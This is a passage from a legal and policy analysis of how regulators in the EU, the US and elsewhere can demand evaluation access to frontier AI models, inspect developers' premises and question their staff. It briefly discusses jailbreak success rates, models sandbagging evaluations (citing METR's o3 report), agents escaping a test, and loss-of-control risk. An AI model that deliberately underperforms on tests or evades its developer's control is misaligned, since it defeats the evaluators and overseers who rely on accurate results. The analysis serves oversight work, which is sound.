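If Norhaven refuses, the Commission can open proceedings, send preliminary findings, wait at least 21 days for a reply and impose a fine of up to €120 million. Article 92 does not let officials walk in and take the weights. Refusing may also help Norhaven. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk when an evaluation has raised serious concern, and a refusal would mean there was no evaluation. The Commission could still request that Norhaven restrict or withdraw the model, which would hurt the company far more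 than the fine. But it would have to justify such a drastic step without its own test results, relying on the university's report and whatever Norhaven had sent.

A firm is less likely to refuse outright than to comply grudgingly. Norhaven might provide an API that breaks down twice a day, or an old version of the model, and insist that it is cooperating. The rule against constraints exists for this situation, but the Commission would have to show that the constraints materially impeded the evaluation.

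Suppose the experts get past the safeguards in 3% of attempts. Norhaven can reply that blocking 97% is excellent. The Act sets no pass mark, and Martino Lena argues that providers still partly control the definitions the AI Office enforces against, including what compliance means. Access would give the Commission a better estimate of the failure rate, but it would still have to argue about whether that rate was too high.

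### If the firm says black-box access is enough

Norhaven's most plausible defence is to offer only the API. It would argue that its attackers have only the API, so testers with the API are in the same position as the people the Commission is worried about. It would add that the weights might reveal weaknesses that no outsider could exploit. CCIA Europe supplies legal arguments for this position. Article 92 mentions APIs first and "further appropriate technical means" afterwards, and Article 78 limits the AI Office to data that is strictly necessary for its powers.

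API access may well be enough if the Commission only wants to know whether an outsider can break the safeguards. Experts who obtain dangerous code through the API have shown that the safeguards can be broken, and access to the weights would not strengthen that proof. The provider would have to offer an API without the usual limits and suspensions.

If the experts try for three weeks and fail, they can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or whether they missed an attack that someone else will find later. With the weights, they could search much more efficiently. Norhaven's point about unexploitable weaknesses is also weaker than it sounds, because attacks that researchers calculate on one model sometimes work on others, so an attacker doesn't always need the target model's weights.

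Black-box access is even less adequate for finding out what the model could do without its safeguards, for example if a thief stole the weights. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Uuk cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked the information needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning. Access to the weights would give experts more ways to look for it, though it would not guarantee detection either.

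Norhaven has no legal right to choose the form of access. Article 92 mentions APIs first but doesn't require the Commission to try them first, and the final regulation did not adopt CCIA Europe's proposed order of preference. But the Commission has to give reasons, and a court could reasonably annul an order for the weights that didn't explain why an API would be insufficient. The Commission can explain this in Norhaven's case, because the suspicion concerns determined attackers and the company's own test with fixed prompts showed that a modest number of attempts can establish little. The Commission should win this argument if its decision says that it wants to measure both the safeguards and the abilities behind them. If the decision mentions only attacks by ordinary users, Norhaven has a decent case for providing only API access.

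Officials could also start with the API and adopt a second decision for the weights if the results are inconclusive. This would be fairer to the firm and easier to defend in court. It would also take longer, and Norhaven might have replaced the model by the time the experts received the weights.

### Use of the power by December 2026

No Article 92 evaluation had become public by early December 2026, and the Commission had probably not ordered one. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, publicly listed evaluating models among the Commission's options after the OpenAI incidents, along with restricting or recalling them in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In December, the Commission had still not gone beyond requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mätzler's 2 December account of the first months of enforcement also describes information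 requests. The Commission could have sent a confidential order to another company, since the regulation does not oblige it to announce one.

The delay has a reasonable explanation. The Commission could not have begun a compliance evaluation until it had assessed the two companies' replies. It could have used the systemic-risk ground without waiting for them, but perhaps it wanted a stronger case before testing a new power against companies that can afford strong legal representation.

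Some governments want officials to have closer access to models than occasional evaluations allow. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs.

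## Entering premises, seizing data and questioning staff

An entry power lets officials search a firm's premises and question its staff directly. It therefore depends much less on the firm's cooperation than demands for documents or orders for testing, where the firm's own staff choose the files or set up the access.

Officials who arrived unannounced at Norhaven, the invented firm, might find the spreadsheet behind its reported failure rate, an earlier test with worse results, and a message suggesting that the team leave that test out. They could then ask whoever wrote the message why they suggested this.

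Original files contain dates, comments and earlier drafts that a polished reply leaves out. An engineer who answers in person can't have the legal department review each answer first.

Officials who search a firm's premises see far more than they need. An engineer's mailbox may hold customers' data, legal advice and news about a colleague's health. Raids also make headlines, even when officials find nothing. Many laws therefore require officials to suspect a violation or get a judge's approval before they can force their way in. US law generally requires a warrant, with exceptions for some closely regulated businesses such as drug factories.

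### The AI Act and the developers of models

The AI Act does not empower the Commission to enter the premises of general-purpose model developers as such. Its chapter on enforcement against them covers documents, evaluations and corrective measures, but does not mention premises. Article 94 gives these developers the procedural rights that firms have under the EU's product safety rules, but the chapter does not adopt the right of entry that those rules give inspectors.

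The Commission's nearest equivalent to a power of entry is its power to demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. A broad reading of this power might allow officials to visit a data centre, but the firm would still have to let them in, and the Commission could only fine it for refusing.

The rules change once a developer puts its model into a product, which the Act calls an AI system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 75a to the Act, which lets the AI Office enter a company's business premises "located in the Union". The article covers systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group. It also covers AI systems within very large online platforms, so Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X, qualifies on both grounds. Exceptions include courts' systems and those in products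 such as medical devices.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists on-site inspections among the AI Office's new powers, but the earlier wording of Article 75, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, already gave the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority (a product safety regulator) over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus spelled out the procedure and added limits. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the AI Office could use these powers from 2 August.

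### How an AI Office inspection would work

EU governments modelled the inspection on competition law, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported during the negotiations. The AI Office must tell the national authority before it enters the premises, but it need not tell the company. Opening a formal investigation would alert the company, because the Office must notify it, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* shows that the Office can inspect before opening one.

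On arrival, officials explain the subject and purpose of the visit, the possible fines and the right to go to the Court of Justice. They can read and copy data on any medium, but Article 75a does not mention taking originals away. They can also ask staff for explanations, record the answers, and seal rooms and records while the inspection lasts. In 2008, the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal in a competition case.

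If the company obstructs the visit, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the AI Office has to apply for it. The judge checks that any force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why officials suspect a breach. But the judge can't demand the AI Office's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the inspection decision was lawful, and by then officials will probably have read the company's files.

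For a large company, the maximum fine for refusal is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as under Article 101. The AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company that takes in €3.65 billion a year averages €10 million a day, so it would owe up to €500,000 for each day it kept officials out. If officials find a breach, they can also bill the company for the cost of supervision.

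The AI Office can therefore inspect OpenAI's offices when investigating ChatGPT, but only to check compliance with the rules for AI systems. In December 2026 those rules were mainly transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and bans on certain practices. Neither gives officials an obvious reason to search for records of how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test.

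They might still come across such records. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those include enforcing the Act's rules on models. In competition law, the Court of Justice has let the Commission open a new inquiry after an accidental find. In 2015, however, it annulled inspections at the rail company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its inspectors beforehand about a separate suspicion that the inspection decision did not mention. The AI Office could probably use a document it found by accident, but a visit that used ChatGPT as a pretext would be hard to defend.

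### High-risk systems

National authorities have clearer powers over what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, which governs product safety inspections, provides for unannounced visits and entry to any premises a firm uses for its business.

Article 74 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated edition, adds full access to the system's documentation and the data the provider used to train and test it. Authorities can see the source code only if they give reasons, need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have either exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

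An inspector can thus enter the office of a firm that sells CV-sorting software more easily than the office of a firm regulated only as a frontier developer. This is largely because the Act's drafters treated systems as products and adopted an existing inspection regime for them, then wrote separate rules for models. The difference is hard to justify by risk. The best defence is that there are only a few frontier developers, all well known to the Commission, whereas national authorities have to check thousands of firms that may not answer written requests.

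For now, though, the authorities have little to inspect, because the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The first condition for seeing source code refers to those duties, so an authority can hardly meet it before those dates. The duties also don't apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly, although systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030.

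### X and Grok

Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission enter the premises of a very large platform and require explanations of its algorithms. A platform that refuses risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover, plus daily penalties. When the Commission opened an investigation into Grok under the Act in January 2026, it listed inspections among its possible next steps. It does not appear to have announced an inspection of X since then.

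Evidence from such a visit might not help the AI Office much. A recital in the Omnibus states that officials may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Two Commission teams might therefore have to copy the same files separately.

French prosecutors searched X's offices first, under criminal law. Their investigation dates from early 2025, when members of parliament complained of bias in X's algorithm (Morales, 2026, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*). In July 2025 X announced that the authorities had demanded its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts. X refused, calling the case politically motivated and objecting to two of the experts it believed would examine the material. The standard French penalty for ignoring such a demand is €3,750, which X could easily afford.

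Prosecutors later widened the case to cover Grok. On 3 February 2026, French police searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) describes suspicions that the company had let Grok make sexualised deepfakes of women and children, and had boosted engagement with far-right content. Grok had also posted Holocaust denial.

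Prosecutors summoned X's owner, Elon Musk, for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took over the case in May. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, a step short of trial. The judges could issue a warrant for anyone who ignored a summons, which would also place them under formal investigation.

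The judges had apparently not done this for Musk by late August, when Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for it in a forthcoming book. Publishing a book about an ongoing case was unwise, since X already claimed the prosecution was political.

The French case shows how a power to enter premises can back up a demand for documents. Refusing to hand over its algorithm would cost X very little money, but the company couldn't stop the police from entering its office. It did have more than six months between its refusal and the search to prepare for a visit. Prosecutors do not seem to have said whether officers found the algorithm, and there is no particular reason to expect that the Paris office held a copy.

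### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

| Law | Who may enter or question | Ground | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Officials of the science ministry may enter offices and workplaces | A suspected breach or a complaint about labelling, safety or "high-impact" AI | No specific fine for refusing entry; up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order to correct a breach |
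| China, interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Several government departments may inspect services; the measures do not mention premises | None needed | Penalties under other laws; otherwise a warning, then suspension of the service |
| UK, Data Protection Act 2018 | The Information Commissioner's staff may enter with a judge's warrant | Reasonable suspicion of a breach or offence, and evidence likely to be on the premises | Obstruction is a crime punishable by a fine |
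| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The Commissioner may summon current and former staff for interview | A suspected breach or offence | A fine of up to £17.5 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if higher |

South Korea's law comes closest to a general entry power over AI companies, because its safety duties cover models trained with very large amounts of computing power. But a general statute on investigations limits surprise inspections by requiring seven days' written notice, unless officials expect the company to destroy evidence. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to reserve investigations for exceptional cases such as deaths. If a company locks its doors to officials, they might have to rely on the ordinary crime of obstructing a public official, which requires violence, threats or deception.

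China's measures mainly require providers to explain their systems to inspectors. Providers must disclose the source, size and type of their training data, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. They must also give technical help. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. Separate police rules issued in 2018 gave officers the right to enter internet companies' offices and machine rooms and copy records.

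In China, the threat of suspension matters more than the fines, because a suspended chatbot earns no revenue. However, the 2023 measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they give inspectors no authority over a model that a laboratory uses only in-house.

British law treats entering premises separately from questioning staff. Before issuing a warrant to enter, a judge normally expects the Information Commissioner to have asked for access and given seven days' notice, unless this would defeat the purpose of the search. Even an urgent search can be slow. In March 2018, under the previous statute, the Commissioner announced on television that she would seek a warrant to search the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and her officers did not get in until four days later.

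The interview power in the 2025 Act may be more useful for AI because it covers former employees. An engineer who resigned over a safety decision may know exactly what happened but no longer has an office to search. Lying in an interview is a crime, though interviewees keep some protection against self-incrimination. The main limit is that the Commissioner's remit does not cover a dangerous model unless it mishandles personal data.

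### When the model runs in another country

If AI Office officials enter the Dublin office of an American developer whose models run in Texas, they may find people who negotiated with European customers, advised on the release of a product or worked on its safety, but they will not find the weights. Officials may be able to use an employee's logged-in laptop to read the same internal messages and test results that staff in California can see.

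Article 75a allows officials to enter only premises in the Union, but it lets them examine relevant data "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored" and does not state where the data must be. French police may use a computer on the premises to read data stored elsewhere, but if they already know the data is abroad, international agreements apply.

The EU courts have so far tended to favour the inspectors. In 2024 the Commission used a law on foreign subsidies to raid the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' mailboxes stored in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over could break Chinese law. The General Court's president refused to suspend the inspection, and Nuctech lost its appeal against that refusal.

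A company can also cut off access to its data remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that when Quebec tax investigators raided Uber's Montreal office in 2015, managers in San Francisco logged the office's computers out remotely, and the investigators left without the evidence they wanted. Under Article 75a, this could count as obstruction and lead to daily penalties. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve its data before a visit, but the company then learns that officials are interested.

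Even a visit to the data centre would reveal little about how the model behaves. The weights are usually spread over many machines, and an official looking at a rack of processors can't tell whether they are running a model or training a new one. The visit could help officials check how many chips the developer has and compare its computing records with what it has declared. They would still need the evaluation access in Article 92 to find out what the model can do, and they could use that access just as well from Brussels.

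Entry powers most affect companies that keep their researchers and records in Europe. Officials would find far more of both at the Paris headquarters of the French developer Mistral than at an American rival's Dublin office. This also gives the rival a reason to keep its safety team in California.

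## Access under pressure: the United States without an inspection statute

Congress has never passed a law specifically allowing federal officials to test an AI model or enter a laboratory to question the people who built it. Yet in 2026 one large American developer limited a release at the government's request, another took two models offline, and six companies promised to hire outside auditors, a commitment the White House calls voluntary.

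The consequences of refusal are a more useful test than the label. If the law punishes a firm for refusing, officials have an inspection power. If nothing happens, the firm is cooperating voluntarily and can stop at any time. Much American practice falls between the two: the firm may lawfully refuse, but the government could then use some other power against it, such as export controls. This pressure is hard to prove because firms seldom refuse, and a company that agrees to every request may fear the consequences of refusing or simply think the requests are sensible.

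### The reporting duty of 2023

The first federal demand aimed at frontier models was compulsory. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (the individual calculations in a training run). A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the weights and how it protected them, and hand over its safety test results.

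The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Act also lets the president demand information and inspect premises. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would have been negligible for OpenAI, but the executive who signed the refusal would have risked prison.

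The 2023 order used only part of this authority. It required companies to report the results of their own tests but gave officials no right to run different ones. Critics doubted that the Act allowed even this, because Congress wrote it to keep industry supplying the military, and a chatbot's safety tests seemed only distantly related to that purpose. The government could reply that the Commerce Department had for decades used the same provision to survey industries that matter to defence. That precedent was probably enough to justify a reporting duty, but it would have been weak support for anything resembling a licence.

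No court had to decide the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department never finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a sharp turn from governing AI's risks to winning a race against China. The Defense Production Act did not change, so another president could restore the reporting duty as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

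### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order on frontier models asks for more than Biden's did but carries no penalty. It invites developers to let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this happens before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so officials could see it well before the public does. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the NSA will run classified benchmarks, so a company may never learn exactly what its model was tested on.

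This would be evaluation access if the developer agrees. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. A firm that declines breaks no rule and can release its model on schedule. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

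The order's history also suggests that the industry was not intimidated and had enough influence to delay the order, which would put companies in a fairly good position to refuse its requests. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

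Their lawyers were more cautious. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules. Once several companies plan for a month of government testing, any company that skips it will have to explain why. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it also had other ways to act against a developer.

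### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced it was disabling two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government ordered it to suspend access for everyone who was not a US national. Anthropic called the order an "export controls directive" and said officials were worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It considered the weaknesses minor and also present in other companies' models. Both models returned on 1 July.

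The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) infers that it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because the commerce secretary reportedly issued it. Under that Act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China.

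If Just Security is right about the legal basis, Anthropic could not safely refuse. A wilful breach of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and the department can also bar a company from exporting. Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans as well, presumably because it could not reliably tell which of its users were Americans.

The government has a respectable legal case. Export law covers software and technology as well as hardware. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which supports an order that reaches a French engineer in San Francisco. The department doesn't have to announce its letters or consult anyone about them. The Act also exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual court review of agencies, so a company is left to argue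 that the department exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution. Judges are generally reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. If a model can help strangers build weapons, waiting for a public rule would also give them time to use it.

The first objection to the order is that giving people access to Claude is not an export. Users send it text and get text back, but never receive the weights, and the Commerce Department has advised since 2009 that letting a customer use computing power remotely is not in itself an export. The government's best reply is that the Act also covers help that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes, even if no product changes hands. But this reply strengthens the second objection, that the order was too broad, because it covered every foreigner in the world and hardly any of them are building weapons. Just Security calls that breadth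 unprecedented and notes that the department's earlier letters dealt with specific counterparties. A jailbreak that helps hackers is also not obviously related to weapons of mass destruction.

The June order's disclaimer of licensing gives Anthropic limited help, because it covers only new requirements created by the order, and the directive presumably relied on an existing one.

On balance, the government's legal position was strong on procedure and much weaker on scope. An order that named particular countries or customers and explained the link to weapons would probably have survived a challenge. The actual order covered all foreigners and might not have survived, but it lasted only 19 days, too short for the courts to settle the question.

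The directive told Anthropic to stop serving people and, as far as is publicly known, did not require the company to show officials anything. There is no evidence that Anthropic had refused to let the government test its models, so the directive can't be read as punishment for refusing. Some observers suspected that the motive was Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon. But a government that can require a licence can also make a test of the model a condition of granting it. Once both sides know this, an official's request to look at a model before release becomes a different kind of request.

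### GPT-5.6 and the September accord

OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, though no known order required this. If OpenAI had refused, the government could have dropped the matter or sent a letter like the one Anthropic received. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the whole arrangement as licensing in practice. That goes a little far for GPT-5.6 alone, because a licensing system would have rules for getting a licence and OpenAI had only a request, but it fairly describes how a cautious company would have to behave.

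The September accord is easier to refuse. Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. It contained four commitments but no deadlines. According to Stan, these were set on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December each company is to hire its external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company should also aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

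The list gives officials nothing to inspect. It does not state what a company must show its auditor or whether the government will receive the auditor's findings. A company could hire a respectable auditor on 30 December, show it very little, and meet the deadline.

Missing the deadline carries no penalty either, but the task force members who set it also hold other government posts. The chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and the vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson of the FTC. The FTC could argue that a company deceives its customers if it publicly promises an audit and then skips it, although the agency would have to find customers who relied on the promise.

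Some evidence suggests that the pressure is mild. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, and neither is known to have suffered for it, though both depend less on their own frontier models than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Signing doesn't seem to protect companies much either. The FTC sent its 50-page demands to OpenAI and Anthropic 15 days after they joined the accord. A company deciding whether to keep its promise would have reason to worry about an investigation, but it could reasonably conclude that one might come even if it kept the promise.

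| Measure | What the government wanted | What happens to a firm that says no |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 to January 2025 | Reports on training, security and safety tests | A fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Up to 30 days with a model before release | Nothing under the order |
| Directive of 12 June 2026 | An end to foreigners' access to two models | Prosecution, fines and loss of export rights, if it rested on export law |
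| GPT-5.6 | A limited release | No stated penalty, with the directive as a precedent |
| September accord and auditor deadline | External auditors and internal controls | No penalty |

### What the bills would let inspectors see

Several bills would replace this guesswork with a legal duty. They differ mainly in who inspects. Some would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess frontier developers, while others would use government officials.

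| Proposal | Who is covered | Who inspects | What they may see | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The Energy Department | Code, training data, weights and details of training | At least $1 million a day, and no deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The same computing threshold, with the closest checks for the largest firms | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Records, staff and systems, as far as reasonably necessary | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and a court order |
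| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Developers of frontier models | Government evaluators inside the company | Models, before internal or external deployment | Civil penalties for violations; the government can also block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | Models awaiting approval | No approval, so no release |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Frontier labs | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | The lab and its models, periodically | Refusal alone would not justify blocking a model |

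The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the government the most access to a company's secrets. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, could request a model's weights. It would test models for dangers such as loss of control, and ObjectSecurity, a security company, notes that some of the testing could be classified. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would also require the department to draw up a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing and continuous monitoring. A developer that refused to comply could not lawfully deploy its model, so few would refuse. The bill's weakness is that it would give the government copies of the most valuable models when access on the developer's own machines might often be enough.

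Opponents blocked another proposal, for an AI Safety Board, in September 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the most detailed of the texts, began as part of a much larger draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and also covered jobs and cybersecurity, and that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. In July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill.

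The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases its audit requirements on developer size. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million over three years and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework is adequate.

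The auditor and the verifier would both get access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work, but under different restrictions. The developer may stop the auditor from taking notes or copying files, and may require it to read everything on the developer's premises. Restrictions on the verifier must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access. Neither provision mentions model weights, though a verifier could argue that "systems" includes them.

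What counts as reasonably necessary depends on what the verifier has to decide. Under the bill, the verifier must decide whether risk reduction is "acceptable", which it is if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. To weigh benefits against risk, a verifier would need to know what the model is good for, so it could plausibly ask for customer data and sales forecasts as well as safety tests. A developer could also defend a fairly dangerous model by showing that it was extremely useful.

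Officials would learn about the company mostly from the verifier. The bill gives them no right to test a model themselves or enter the company's offices. They receive the verifier's report at the same time as the developer, at least every six months, and can demand the unredacted version and the material behind it. After a serious incident, the Commerce Department can order a new assessment. These powers amount to a production demand for the results of someone else's inspection, which works well if that inspection was thorough.

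A developer might hire the most lenient verifier it can find. To discourage leniency, the bill requires the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a reason to report anything doubtful. People harmed by an approved model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so losing its licence is the main risk it faces. That risk may be enough if there are many developers to work for, but with perhaps half a dozen very large ones, losing a single client could hurt a verifier almost as much as losing its licence.

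A developer that shuts out its verifier could owe up to $1 million per day for each violation, but a single violation would have to last 300 days to match the EU's maximum fine for a company with annual turnover of $10 billion. The penalty also requires a lawsuit by the US attorney general or the attorney general of a participating state. But the court can order the developer to give the verifier access, and penalties could build up before the judge rules, which doesn't happen when a firm ignores an FTC demand.

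The bill also deals with orders like the one Anthropic received. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend it immediately for up to 45 days, and then for renewable 90-day periods. Defying the order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground.

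Under these rules, Anthropic would have received the preliminary basis for the June order and, if it asked for a hearing, the information behind it. But a court could not review the first 45 days unless the company raised a constitutional claim, and the June directive lasted only 19 days. An administration that preferred an export letter could also easily avoid the ban on other routes by citing general national security concerns rather than an imminent catastrophe.

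Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Representative Lori Trahan's later version of the bill keeps the verification organisations and the power to block models, and contains no binding federal safety standards. It leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July bill, has not formally joined the revision.

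### Officials inside the company, or a licence to release

The SAFE AI Act would be the nearest thing to standing supervision of American developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. The models would have to meet government standards. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities.

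Evaluators working inside the companies would not depend on a verifier's summary, and they could notice problems nobody had thought to ask about. But they would also take up a great deal of the government's scarce expertise. Placing a few in each of six American companies would use up most of a team the size of the EU's 36-person evaluation unit. Private verifiers can at least pay market salaries to attract such experts.

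The bill is still a draft. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, proposes emergency powers and civil penalties but doesn't specify the size of the penalties. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three current ones, but point out that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model but would have no evaluators inside the companies to find one.

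Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had praised the idea of truly independent monitors within AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Under his bill, verification organisations would do the assessment, but a company would need government approval to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

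Even a developer that dislikes licensing has a reason to support the bill, because a firm that refused inspection would know what it was giving up. OpenAI could not have known that when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. The drawback is that the government could stop a release without needing a reason, by taking a long time to approve it.

### Anthropic's proposal

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company circulated and Politico published in October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. The labs could pay them, so long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk on the bill's list would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

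To block a model, the government would have to persuade a court that the model posed an imminent risk of harm above the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would be weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. His concern is reasonable, because the government already has a power that it used to take two of Anthropic's models offline almost immediately. Anthropic has an equally good reason to want a judge involved, because the government never publicly explained that order.

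Anthropic's proposal is weakest on inspection. A court would want evidence of imminent danger, and much of it would come from evaluators whom the lab can pay and the government has not vetted. Anthropic could keep the requirement to go to court and still accept licensed verifiers with a right to unredacted records. Its spokesperson defended the proposal as a set of "sensible policies".

The bills now before Congress will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The deadline for hiring auditors is three days earlier, on 31 December 2026.

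## The trade secret objection

Whichever of these bills becomes law, developers will probably greet the first inspectors with the claim that what they want to see is a trade secret. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A developer's weights, training data and methods are trade secrets.
2. Showing them to officials endangers their secrecy.
3. The law protects trade secrets as property.
4. So the state must leave them alone, pay for them, or limit what it looks at.

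AI companies have more reason than most to worry about exposing trade secrets. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, points out that trade secret law is often the only protection they have. Model weights come from a mathematical process with no human author, so copyright probably doesn't cover them. Patents require a definable invention, but much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and know-how. Unlike a patent, which survives publication, a trade secret is permanently lost once competitors know it.

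### What counts as a secret

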